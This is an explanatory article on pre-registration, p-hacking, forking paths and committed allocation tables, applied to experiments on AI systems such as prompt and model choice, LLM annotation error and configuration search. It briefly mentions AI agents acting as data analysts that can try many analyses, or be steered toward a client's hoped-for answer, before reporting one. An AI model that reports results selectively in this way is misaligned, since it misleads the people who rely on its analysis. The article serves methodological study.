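# Pre-registration and committed allocation tables in experiments on AI systems: what they guard against and what they leave open

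## Why results mislead when choices are made after seeing the data

A result computed correctly from honest data can still mislead if someone chose the test, the outcome or the assignment of conditions based on how the results came out. Pre-registration and committed allocation tables both address this problem. Pre-registration means depositing a study's hypotheses, design and analysis plan in a dated record before the data exist. An allocation table lists the condition that each unit in an experiment (a person, a prompt, a session) gets. Researchers commit to the table by publishing a short cryptographic fingerprint of it before the experiment starts, so that others can detect any later change. Medicine adopted registration first, and psychology and economics followed. Vaccaro (2026) argued in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that research on AI systems should do the same.

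### The p-value and the 5% convention

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether polite wording makes a chatbot more accurate. She words a random half of 400 questions politely and the rest bluntly. The chatbot correctly answers 130 of the 200 polite questions and 110 of the 200 blunt ones. Politeness may have helped, but the polite half may also have contained more easy questions by chance. To weigh that possibility, she assumes that wording makes no difference (the null hypothesis) and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one she saw. That probability, called the p-value, is about 0.04 here.

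A p-value describes how well the data fit an assumed explanation, not how likely that explanation is to be true. A p-value of 0.04 therefore does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 4% chance of being true. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against this reading in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, which the American Statistical Association approved in 2016. A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect, because a trivial difference can produce a tiny p-value in a large enough sample.

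By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. The threshold goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, whom *Null hypothesis significance testing* quotes as finding it "convenient to take this point as a limit". His rivals Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson never recommended a fixed threshold and, according to *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, wanted each investigator to set the error rates. The threshold limits false positives, which are significant results where no effect exists. If the null hypothesis is true and a researcher runs one test that she chose beforehand, she has a 5% chance of a false positive.

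The 5% cap on false positives fails when a researcher runs several tests and is free to report any of them. Each test of a true null hypothesis has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect, so across k independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* (Szucs, 2016) gives 9.75% for two tests and 40% for ten. The chance is 64% for twenty tests and over 99% for a hundred, the latter calculated in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* (Jafari and Ansari-Pour, 2018). A researcher who tries eleven useless wordings on eleven fresh sets of questions therefore has a 43% chance of finding at least one that appears to work.

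A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with twenty tests a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025. A reader who sees only the successful test cannot apply the correction without knowing how many tests were run.

### How the extra tests arise

Researchers have separate names for different kinds of unreported choice. P-hacking means trying several analyses or set-ups and reporting the one that reaches significance. For example, a marketing researcher might measure how much people like a product and how much they would pay for it, test each measure and their average, and report whichever result came out best. Optional stopping means checking the result as data come in and stopping once it is significant. A researcher might test twenty people per group and recruit ten more only if the first result is not significant. Outcome switching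 means replacing the outcome that researchers had planned to judge the study by. A drug trial designed to measure patients at the end of treatment might instead report results from an earlier time point, when the drug looked better.

A researcher can also leave the analysis as it is and change the stated hypothesis. For example, a psychologist might expect Democrats to do better on a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. If she finds this pattern only among men and then writes the paper as a test of the theory that men are more ideological, she presents a hypothesis she found in the data as though she had predicted it. Methodologists call this HARKing, for "hypothesising after the results are known".

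Reporting bias is the distortion that arises when results are published or left out according to what they show. It affects whole studies as well as single analyses. In 1986 John Simes compared two pooled analyses of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, one of published trials and one of registered trials, and got different results. In *Registering transparency*, a history of trial registration, Fernández-González (2023) credits Simes with being the first to show that missing trials change the interpretation of the evidence.

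*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that a few of these choices together can support an impossible conclusion, in this case that hearing a song makes people younger, even when every number reported is true. Twenty undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and then gave their date of birth. After adjustment for the age of each participant's father, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (20.1 against 21.5 years, p = 0.040).

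The paper then gives the full account. The study had 34 students and three songs, but the authors left the third song out of the report. The students answered a dozen questions, any of which could have served as an outcome or an adjustment. The authors looked at the results after about every ten participants and had not fixed a stopping point in advance. Without the father's age in the analysis, the p-value was 0.33.

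Simmons and colleagues also measured how often each kind of freedom produces a false positive. They simulated 15,000 samples in which no effect existed and counted how many gave a significant result on at least one of the available tests.

| Freedom the researcher uses | False-positive rate at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| Two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
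| Adjusting for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Three conditions, with the option of dropping one | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

The first row involves three tests, but its rate is below the 14.3% that the formula gives for three independent ones because related outcomes tend to succeed or fail together. The formula therefore overstates the false-positive rate for overlapping tests. Even so, the researcher in the last row is more likely than not to find an effect that isn't there. A stricter threshold only partly helps. With all four freedoms in use, 21.5% of the samples still yielded a p-value below 0.01. Frequent checking also raises the false-positive rate. A researcher who starts with ten observations per group and tests after every further one, up to fifty, gets a false positive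 22% of the time.

### The garden of forking paths

These simulations describe a researcher who tries several analyses and picks one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a p-value can mislead even when the researcher runs a single, sensible analysis, if different data would have led her to a different and equally sensible one. Running only one analysis therefore does not rule out the problem, though many researchers assume it does.

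Gelman and Loken write the test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is all the choices that go into the test, such as which cases to exclude, what to adjust for, and which comparison to make. Under pre-registration, the researcher settles φ before the data arrive. Someone who is fishing computes the test under many versions of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken believe that most researchers do something in between, T(y; φ(y)), running one test whose settings depend on the data. The psychologist with the mathematics problem may have looked at her results once, noticed the pattern among men, and found the explanation obvious. If the pattern had appeared among women instead, another explanation would have seemed just as obvious (women are more sensitive to context, say). She ran only one test, but different data could have led her to other tests that also came out significant,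 and the 5% false-positive rate has to account for all of them.

Two papers published in the same journal in the same year show how wide the choice of comparison can be. Both looked for effects of the menstrual cycle on behaviour. One, on whether women wear red or pink, compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days. The other, on voting intentions, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. When the clothing study was criticised, its researchers replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, which earlier work had suggested. Gelman and Loken accept this, but answer that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and nobody had fixed in advance which of these the study would test.

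A p-value describes how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed, so it depends on how the researcher would have analysed data that never occurred. Gelman and Loken admit that there is something odd about criticising researchers for analyses they never ran. The harder problem is that outsiders cannot observe what a researcher would have done with different data, though a plan deposited beforehand largely settles this. Gelman and Loken add that these unseen alternative analyses would matter much less where real effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

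Exploring data is still legitimate. Exploratory analysis looks for hypotheses in the data, and confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. The p-value keeps its usual meaning only in confirmatory analysis, so a paper misleads readers when it presents exploratory analysis as confirmatory.

### How registration began and spread

Doctors were discussing trial registers decades before psychologists took up the idea. Thomas Chalmers raised the possibility of one covering all of medicine in a 1977 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and Simes called for an international register in a 1986 paper. In 1997 the US Congress ordered a public register for trials of drugs against serious or life-threatening diseases. That register, ClinicalTrials.gov, went online on 29 February 2000, according to the site's own chronology, *History, Policies, and Laws*.

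A scandal then sped up the adoption of trial registration. In 2004 the attorney general of New York sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for withholding negative findings about its antidepressant Paxil in children. In a 1998 internal memo, company staff had called it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug's efficacy had not been demonstrated. Fernández-González considers the case decisive in getting the World Health Organization involved. In 2006 the organization declared that all clinical trials should be registered. The major medical journals already required registration for publication by then, and in 2008 the World Medical Association added it to its code of research ethics, the Declaration of Helsinki.

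Psychologists confronted this problem after Daryl Bem published nine experiments in 2011 that appeared to show psychic ability. Critics objected to the lack of a detailed analysis plan and to after-the-fact analyses presented as confirmatory. *Registered reports* recounts that some of them noticed the same faults in much ordinary behavioural research. Parapsychologists had in fact used an early form of registration long before mainstream psychologists did, as Wiseman and Watt (2026) point out in *Study preregistration*. In 2015, a large project repeated published psychology studies. By Vaccaro's summary, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Not every failed repeat means that the original was a false positive, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

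Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who ran the Beatles experiment, at first asked researchers only to disclose every measure, condition and exclusion. They later concluded that registration is better, because outsiders can verify it. They estimated that almost no psychologists were pre-registering in 2010 (Simmons et al., 2018). In December 2015 they launched AsPredicted, a website that turns the answers to eight questions into a time-stamped page, and more than a thousand people used it in its first year. In economics, the American Economic Association (AEA) opened a registry for randomised trials in 2013. Research on language technology moved more slowly. *Preregistering NLP research* (2021) reports a search of the field's main archive that found only four papers mentioning pre-registration.

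### What random assignment is for

Random assignment guards against differences between the groups that exist before the experiment begins, which registering the analysis does not prevent. If office workers decide for themselves whether to use an AI assistant, those who do may be younger, keener or better at the job, and any difference in output could come from those traits rather than from the assistant. If a lottery decides instead, the two groups are alike on average in all traits, including those nobody thought to measure.

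Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so a single draw can still put more of the skilled workers on one side. Researchers can limit this by randomising within blocks of similar units. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, a guide for social scientists, describes an experiment on tax payment in Malawi with 80 neighbourhoods of about 20 households each, in which half the households in every neighbourhood receive the treatment. The p-value allows for the imbalance that remains. One way to compute it is to keep the results as they are, reassign the conditions at random many times by the same procedure, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. This calculation is valid only if the real allocation came from that same random procedure, which is not the case if someone drew several allocations and kept a favourite.

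Neither safeguard can replace the other. The Beatles experiment assigned its participants at random and still produced an absurd result, and even a perfect analysis plan cannot fix a rigged assignment.

### Four kinds of experiment on AI systems

In the first kind of AI experiment, the model is the subject. Researchers give a language model economic games, moral dilemmas or reasoning problems and study its responses, much as a psychologist studies volunteers. They randomly assign each prompt, conversation or session to a condition, such as whether a question mentions a high or a low number before asking for an estimate. Vaccaro is mainly concerned with this kind of experiment, where another run takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can run twenty tests in a morning.

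Researchers can also use a model as the measuring instrument, for example to grade essays or score another model's answers. When the model is shown two competing answers, they might randomise the order, since such judges can favour an answer because of its position.

Other experiments study people using AI. They randomly assign each person to work with or without the AI system, or sometimes randomly choose which tasks allow it. Of the experiments on AI systems, these are the most like clinical trials, with human volunteers and the costs that come with them.

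Finally, the analyst may be an AI agent that receives a dataset and a question, then chooses the exclusions, adjustments and test itself. Researchers can study how it chooses by giving many separate runs of the agent the same data and randomising the instructions, so that some runs get a neutral question and others are told which answer the client hopes for. The problem of forking paths remains, and the agent can try a great many analyses before it reports one.

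## The choices open to someone running an experiment on an AI system

The researcher who tested polite wording on a chatbot had to pick a model, write two versions of the prompt and decide how to mark the answers before she had a p-value to report. Vaccaro lists 31 such choices for experiments on AI agents, from the choice of model to which runs go into the paper. A configuration is one full setting of the model version, prompt, sampling parameters, and parsing and exclusion rules. A researcher can change any part of it after seeing results, and many of these changes can't be detected from the published work.

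### The model and its settings

The researcher might try models from several companies and report only those on which politeness helped, or switch to a newer version when the old one shows nothing. The effect of switching models is easiest to isolate when the model is the measuring instrument, because the rest of the study can stay the same. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) reanalysed a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American first- and second-graders, using eight language models to score essays that humans had originally graded. The scores from all eight models showed that the programme improved writing, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 using the human scores. In a study of Russian state television, changing the model could reverse the result. Labels from some models supported the original finding that reports tended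 to credit officials with good economic news, while labels from others implied that reports tended to blame officials for bad news.

Choosing a more accurate model to label the data can make the estimate worse. Yang and Wang simulated a drug-safety study of 10,000 patient records with a true effect of 1.0 and three imaginary annotators. One annotator mislabelled 15% of the records at random, which gave an estimate of 0.62. The other two were right about 94% of the time, but one missed side effects mainly in patients on the new drug, which gave 0.37, and the other missed them mainly in the comparison group, which gave 1.43. The bias depends on which group an annotator's errors fall in, and overall accuracy does not measure that.

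Companies can also update a model without changing its name. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, describe a test by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who gave the same model the same labelling tasks over several months. The labels varied enough to affect estimates based on them and the statistical significance of those estimates.

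Sampling parameters control how random each response is. A language model generates text in units called tokens, and the temperature setting determines how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. Even at a temperature of zero, where it should always pick the most probable token, repeated runs can differ because of the computing infrastructure. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites tests in which these differences alone gave accuracy a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. A researcher who dislikes a result can therefore sometimes get a different one by rerunning the experiment with the same settings.

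The inference budget is the amount of computation the model may use, such as the maximum number of tokens or turns. Vaccaro worries that a researcher might give one condition a larger budget than another and so produce the expected difference. With agents, the researcher can also choose which tools to provide, how many agents take part and whether they remember earlier trials. Memory can undermine random assignment too. In an experiment comparing polite and blunt questions, for example, the two conditions are no longer separate if the chatbot remembers a polite question when it answers a blunt one.

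### The prompt and the questions

Researchers usually refine a prompt by reading the model's output, so it can be hard to tell where preparing an experiment ends and running it begins. They can reword the instructions, reorder them, or add examples that steer the model towards the hypothesis. In tests on a prompt about investors, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that restructuring the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings that meant the same thing. Replacing words with synonyms moved them by only about 3 points, which was within the range of chance.

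*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports a case where two reasonable prompts gave different estimates of public opinion. A model called Mistral labelled the stance that texts took on abortion. It labelled 37.1% of the texts "against" when the prompt emphasised safety, and 53.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Both figures were well below the 67.5% in the reference labels.

Prompt wording can have little effect on an average score and still change individual judges' ratings. Messing studied a safety benchmark in which three models judged whether chatbot responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, prompt wording on its own for less than 0.5%, and the combination of prompt and judge for another 12.4%. Rewording the prompt raised some judges' ratings and lowered others', so the changes largely cancelled out across the panel,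 which can't happen when a researcher uses a single judge. The kind of task probably matters too. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found labels to be least stable across equivalent prompts in tasks that call for interpretation, whereas 94% of the ratings in Messing's benchmark were "safe" and most items left little room for interpretation.

The researcher chooses the questions as well as the prompt. If politeness helps with arithmetic but not with history, she can drop the history questions and present the study as one about arithmetic. She can also choose whether to ask each question once or ten times, and stop when the result is significant.

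Adding more questions narrows an ordinary confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, but does not reduce the error that comes from having picked one particular judge and one particular prompt. With enough questions, a researcher can get a very precise estimate that mostly reflects her choice of judge. In Messing's safety and political-ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that took these choices into account.

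### From responses to a reported result

Models often reply in ways that do not fit the planned categories. Asked for a number, a model may answer "between 40 and 50". The researcher must then choose a parsing rule, such as taking the midpoint, taking the first number or discarding the answer, and few readers check which rule was used.

How refusals are scored can matter even more. In the politeness experiment, the chatbot scored 65% on the polite questions and 55% (110 of 200) on the blunt ones. Suppose 30 of the wrong answers to blunt questions were refusals, and the chatbot refused no polite ones. If the researcher leaves the refusals out instead of counting them as wrong, the blunt score becomes 110 out of 170, or 65%, and the effect of politeness disappears. Either rule is defensible, since a refusal doesn't help the user but also isn't a factual mistake. She could also resend the refused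 questions until the chatbot answers, which would give another score.

The remaining choices are mostly familiar from psychology. The researcher can measure accuracy, a score on a marking scheme, or the share of problems the model solves at least once in several attempts. She can average over runs in different ways, remove outliers, and adjust for differences between models. She also decides which runs to report.

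*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a hypothetical nutrition researcher who asks a model to judge from food diaries whether her programme made people eat less. The first prompt shows no effect, so she rewords it, changes the output format and adjusts the temperature until the result is significant, then publishes only the final configuration. Anyone who reruns it may well get the same answer, so the finding appears to replicate. Publishing the code, which many machine-learning researchers regard as sufficient, would not reveal the configurations she discarded either. Vaccaro's proposed registration template therefore asks researchers to disclose which prompts and models they tried beforehand.

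### One question, 2,430 configurations

Vaccaro shows how far these choices can move a result with an experiment on anchoring. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to give an answer closer to that number, and this is one of the most widely replicated findings in research on human judgement. Vaccaro asked whether language models do the same, and varied six parts of the experiment:

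| Part of the experiment | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | 9, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | 3: a human-like persona, an incentive, or none |
| Distance of the anchor | 3: high, medium or low |
| Delivery of the anchor | 3: as a comparison, embedded in the question, or incidental |
| Estimation question | 5 |
| Outliers | 2: included or excluded |

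These options combine to give 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 configurations. For each one, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, which is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

A researcher could therefore report that language models have a human-like anchoring bias, no anchoring bias, or the reverse bias. She could even present the chosen result as robust. Vaccaro imagines a paper reporting "consistent evidence" of anchoring across three models from different families, without mentioning that the three came from a larger set in which most combinations would have given a different result.

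Vaccaro's experiment shows that a researcher could reach contradictory conclusions by choosing different configurations, which is enough for Vaccaro's argument. It doesn't settle whether language models are prone to anchoring, and Vaccaro doesn't claim it does. Nor does it show that anyone has searched through configurations in this way, and finding out how often a researcher would reach a wrong conclusion would take a different kind of study. The range of scores also probably overstates how much of the variation is arbitrary. Including or excluding outliers is a choice between two analyses of the same responses, but one company's model may really be more prone to anchoring than another's, and a distant anchor may really work differently from a near one. Some of the spread therefore likely reflects how the models actually behave. Random noise would also push some of the 2,430 scores towards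 the extremes.

### How often the choice changes a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, carried out such a study for text annotation, where researchers use a model to label documents and then analyse the labels. They gave 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets to 18 models, with five to seven prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with the labels from every configuration, and counted an error whenever the two conclusions differed.

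The table compares GPT-4o's error rate with the share of hypotheses for which at least one configuration gave the wrong answer. GPT-4o was the model with the lowest overall risk. The false positive rate is the share of errors among hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant effect, and the other two error rates are shares of the hypotheses where the labels showed a significant effect.

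| Error | GPT-4o, average over prompts | At least one configuration of any model |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Real effect missed | 31.7% | 98.1% |
| Significant effect in the wrong direction | 4.3% | 68.3% |

Baumann and colleagues combine the three errors into one figure by averaging the error rates for hypotheses with and without an effect. Labels from GPT-4o led to a wrong conclusion 31% of the time, compared with about 50% for the smallest models and 53% for random labels.

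The second column describes someone who is trying to cheat. Even when that person could use only the seven best models, false positives were available for 69.7% of the hypotheses. This is partly because each task had at least 90 configurations, and 90 independent tests of a true null hypothesis would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The 26.3% is more troubling because it involves no searching. Random labels gave false positives only 8% of the time, so the model's mistakes must have followed patterns that happened to line up with the groups under comparison. A researcher who registered one GPT-4o prompt in advance and stuck to it could not search for a false positive, but would still risk getting one from such mistakes.

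High accuracy offered limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, some configurations scored 93% on a standard measure of labelling performance and still gave the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses. Errors were most common when the p-value from the human labels was close to 0.05, where the risk of a false positive approached 70%. Some of these errors are weak evidence about the models, because a different set of human coders could easily have put a result that close to the threshold on the other side of it.

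The study's main weakness is that it treats human labels as the truth. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question that assumption in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models apply the same instructions. Recent models agreed with the three human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on texts that also divided the humans. Some of what Baumann and colleagues count as model error may therefore be ambiguity in the text. Their team removed texts on which annotators disagreed, but could not do this for several datasets that had only one human label per text. However, they found no link between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions, which is hard to explain if ambiguity is the main cause.

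Someone looking for a convenient result can exploit differences between models' labels, whether they arise from model errors or ambiguous texts. Later studies continue to find that these differences affect conclusions. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) summarises Yang and colleagues' re-analysis of fourteen published studies, in which the choice of model often shifted the estimates and sometimes reversed their statistical significance. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models rate how exposed various jobs are to AI, using the same tasks and scoring rules. The average rating differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. Depending on the model, the estimated effect on county-level outcomes ranged from significantly negative to positive but insignificant. In November 2026, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera reported that the choice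 of measurement could also reverse the sign of an estimate in their own analyses of three datasets.

Researchers can correct for labelling errors by having people label a random sample of the texts, but this makes estimates less precise. Baumann and colleagues found that the correction brought false positives down to the expected level but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

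### Cost and flexibility

Vaccaro explains why experiments on AI agents are especially vulnerable by comparing fields on how easy it is to try another configuration and how many defensible configurations there are. Studies of people also offer many choices, but each new version requires recruiting and paying participants and getting ethical approval. Traditional machine-learning benchmarks are easy to rerun, but they come with fixed questions and standard scores. Experiments on AI agents combine the ease of rerunning a benchmark with the flexibility of a psychology study. Horton and colleagues (2023) draw the opposite lesson from the ease of rerunning and doubt that registration has much benefit.

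Benchmarks are less constrained than Vaccaro's rough comparison suggests. Messing cites a study in which minor changes to the order of the answer choices moved models by up to eight places in the ranking on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Developers have also submitted several versions of a model to a public leaderboard and kept the best score.

Some experiments belong in two of Vaccaro's categories. The literacy trial involved thousands of children in 30 schools, and repeating it would be slow and expensive. But once the essays existed, Yang and Wang could have them scored eight times without returning to the schools. A researcher could do the same in private and publish whichever set of scores showed the largest effect.

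## What the registered plan fixes, and how departures from it are handled

If a researcher registers only that a language model will score those essays, she can still have them scored eight times and publish the largest effect. A plan constrains her only if an outsider with the plan and the raw responses can work out which result she should have reported.

### Vague and binding clauses

The politeness experiment shows roughly how much detail that takes. Both columns below describe the same study, in which a random half of the 400 questions are worded politely.

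| Part of the plan | Vague clause | Binding clause |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.1 | The dated version gpt-4.1-2025-04-14; record the model name that comes back with every response |
| Prompts | A polite and a blunt version of each question | The 800 prompts in the attached file, word for word |
| Sampling | Default settings | Temperature 0, at most 500 output tokens, one response per question |
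| Retries | Repeat failed calls | If no response arrives, try up to three more times, then count the answer as wrong; never retry because of what a response contains |
| Refusals and exclusions | Exclude invalid responses | Count refusals and unreadable answers as wrong; exclude nothing |
| Outcome | Accuracy | D = (correct polite answers ÷ 200) − (correct blunt answers ÷ 200), marked against the attached answer key |
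| Test and threshold | Test whether politeness helps | Two-sided z-test for two proportions; conclude that politeness helps only if p < 0.05 and D ≥ 0.05 |
| Stopping rule | About 400 questions | Stop after all 400 questions; run no analysis before then |

Suppose the results are the same as before, including the 30 refusals of blunt questions. The vague plan allows the researcher to report either a gap of ten percentage points or, by treating refusals as invalid, almost no gap. Under the binding plan, she picked the rule for refusals before she knew which rule would favour her. With that rule, D is 0.10 and p is about 0.04, so she has to conclude that politeness helps.

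The choice of formula can determine whether a result counts as a success, even when nobody disputes the data. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a hosted model 100 requests to rank ten candidate solutions to a problem, then repeated the same requests at least 24 hours later. They had registered that at least 99% of the full rankings should match. Only 78% did, but the top-ranked candidate stayed the same in 95% of cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of candidates kept their order. If Zhu and Zhang had registered only that the rankings should be "stable", they could have picked one of the higher figures and reported success.

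Even a careful plan can be ambiguous. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained a small language model to use software tools and registered a check on its final success rate. In one condition, the wording could mean success on tests with simulated grading errors or on tests without them. Sakib reports both results (differences of 1.5 and 1.4 percentage points), and the choice between them did not change the conclusion because the hypothesis failed on other grounds.

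### A template, a protocol and a checklist

Vaccaro's template covers everything in the table and adds fields for more complex experiments. For a model that anyone can download, researchers give the hash of the exact file and any compression they applied. For a model they reach over the internet, they give the interface version and the access date. If a second model scores the responses, they also register its version, its prompt and what they will do when it refuses. A study of robustness must list every model and prompt variant beforehand and report them all. Researchers also attest that they have not started collecting data. Vaccaro admits that this does not guarantee honesty, but it makes breaking the commitment more damaging to a researcher's reputation.

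*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for whole evaluation projects, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized teams. It has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. Evaluators register at the end of the third phase and explain any deviations in a final report at the end of the sixth. They may show the registration only to selected reviewers, in which case everyone else has to trust those reviewers.

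Carro and colleagues' protocol allows more changes after registration than Vaccaro's template. Vaccaro expects researchers to finish piloting before they register and to disclose it, whereas Carro and colleagues place pilot tests after registration and let evaluators adjust the protocol in response. Evaluators may also adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the full data. That is sensible when the aim is to describe what a system can do. In a hypothesis test, it brings back the problem of forking paths, because the data can influence the choice of analysis, although a reader of the final report could at least see which choices the evaluators made. Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol by applying it retrospectively to five existing evaluations and to one hypothetical case, so it is too early to know whether using it changes what evaluators conclude.

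Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) wrote GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for behavioural and social science, which *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces. The checklist also covers studies in which a model helped to generate hypotheses or write survey questions, which Vaccaro's template does not. Researchers describe in the past tense how they used each model, with separate entries if different models did different jobs. An accurate entry records what the researcher did, but on its own it cannot establish when she decided to do it, so a checklist complements a registered plan and can't replace it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) supplies both.

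### Plans that branch

Some decisions have to wait for data. If the chatbot answers 97% of the questions correctly, polite wording can barely improve its accuracy, and the researcher needs harder questions. Vaccaro's template allows for this through staged registration, in which researchers register the first stage along with rules for what follows. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researchers will lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%.

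The problem with an unregistered study is that its settings, φ in Gelman and Loken's notation, depend on the data in a way nobody has written down. A staged plan still lets the settings depend on the data, but it fixes the function φ(y) in advance, so a reader can work out what the researcher would have done with other results. What triggers a branch also matters. Vaccaro's rule depends on overall accuracy, from which the researcher cannot tell whether polite or blunt wording is ahead. If the researcher also keeps the pilot questions out of the final test, the branch cannot bias the result towards either wording.

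Zhu and Zhang had no such stage when they set out to study whether a model can tell from a partial solution if the final answer will be correct. They registered stability thresholds that the model had to meet first, and it missed the two most important ones, the 99% threshold for repeated requests and a correlation of 0.90 between rankings made in the same session. The actual correlation was 0.40. They had measured neither quantity before fixing its threshold, and concluded that no instrument of this kind could have passed. They estimate that a pilot of about a thousand calls, 2% of what they eventually used, would have revealed this. They now recommend measuring the noise in a pilot, simulating how often a good and a bad instrument would pass, and only then fixing the threshold.

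### Plans without a significance test

Vaccaro argues that a plan can just as well fix a quantity to estimate, in reply to researchers who object that registration ties them to p-values. For the politeness experiment, the researcher could register that she will report D with a 95% confidence interval and make no yes-or-no claim. She would then report a gain of 10 percentage points, with an interval from 0.4 to 19.6. Carro and colleagues build their protocol around what they call an estimator, which may be a benchmark score, a model that predicts performance on new tasks, or the probability and severity of a harmful failure.

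A researcher can also register many configurations. A single registered prompt is an arbitrary choice among thousands, and a result from it may not hold for others. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of models, prompts and parameter ranges together with a rule for combining the results, such as pooling them or reporting the worst case. The conclusion then applies to a defined range of configurations, and the researcher cannot drop those with conflicting results.

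Prediction studies need a different arrangement, because developing a predictive model means trying many versions. Researchers normally hold back a test set and use it once, at the end. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose registering twice. Before any training, researchers fix the question, the outcome, how they will divide the data, the measure of success and the simple baselines they will compare against. They register again before they open the test set. The first registration matters because researchers can make a problem easier by redefining it. In one study of social media posts, a model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten reposts was almost 100% accurate. Few posts get that many, so guessing "no" every time is nearly always right. When used to predict the number of reposts, the model explained only about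 35% of the variation.

Hofman and colleagues had machine-learning researchers try the template on an example problem. Without it, several might have reported biased performance estimates, but a handful of interviews can't show how often that would happen in practice.

### Amendments before the data

Researchers also change plans in ways that no branch covers. How a change affects the strength of a test depends mainly on what the researcher knew when she made it. If she files a dated amendment before the relevant data exist, the results cannot have influenced her, and the test keeps its error rate.

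Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, amended their plan repeatedly. They gave AI agents a budget of 60 simulated laboratory measurements and recorded how often the agents re-tested a candidate instead of trying a new one. At one point they registered a cap on repeat measurements. In trial runs, the agents responded by proposing new candidates, most of which were unusable, so Karim and Keon withdrew the cap before the main run of that experiment. They lost the experiment, but the others were not affected. Because they had registered the cap, readers can find out that they tried it, whereas an unregistered idea that failed in trial runs would probably have left no public record.

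The researchers registered their later additions, including a replication, before collecting the data for them. Only one of the six comparisons in the original plan had remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, telling one model how to choose its final candidate improved its choice by 0.07 points, on a scale where the best candidate scored 8.76. The replication used 120 new runs and found an improvement of 0.008 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

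Sakib's amendment is a less clear-cut case. Sakib wanted to know whether an agent learns faster when all its attempts at a task meet the same random faults, and froze the plan on 8 September 2026, after one pilot run. The plan called for measurements at six points in that run, but Sakib had saved the model at only two of them after the start. The amendment kept the measurements that were still possible and added a second run with all six. It also changed how some quantities would be calculated. None of the measurements it governed existed yet, so Sakib could not have fitted the amendment to their results. But Sakib already knew how the pilot had turned out, which makes the amended test somewhat weaker than one planned before any results were known.

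Sakib did not change the main criteria for faster learning. The plan required an average advantage of at least 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an advantage in each of three pairs of runs. With faulty tools, the average was 0.037, but the advantage in one pair was −0.002, so Sakib reported a miss. A reader shown only the average would have taken the result for a success. With faulty grading, the average was 0.003, which was also a miss.

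### Disclosed and silent deviations

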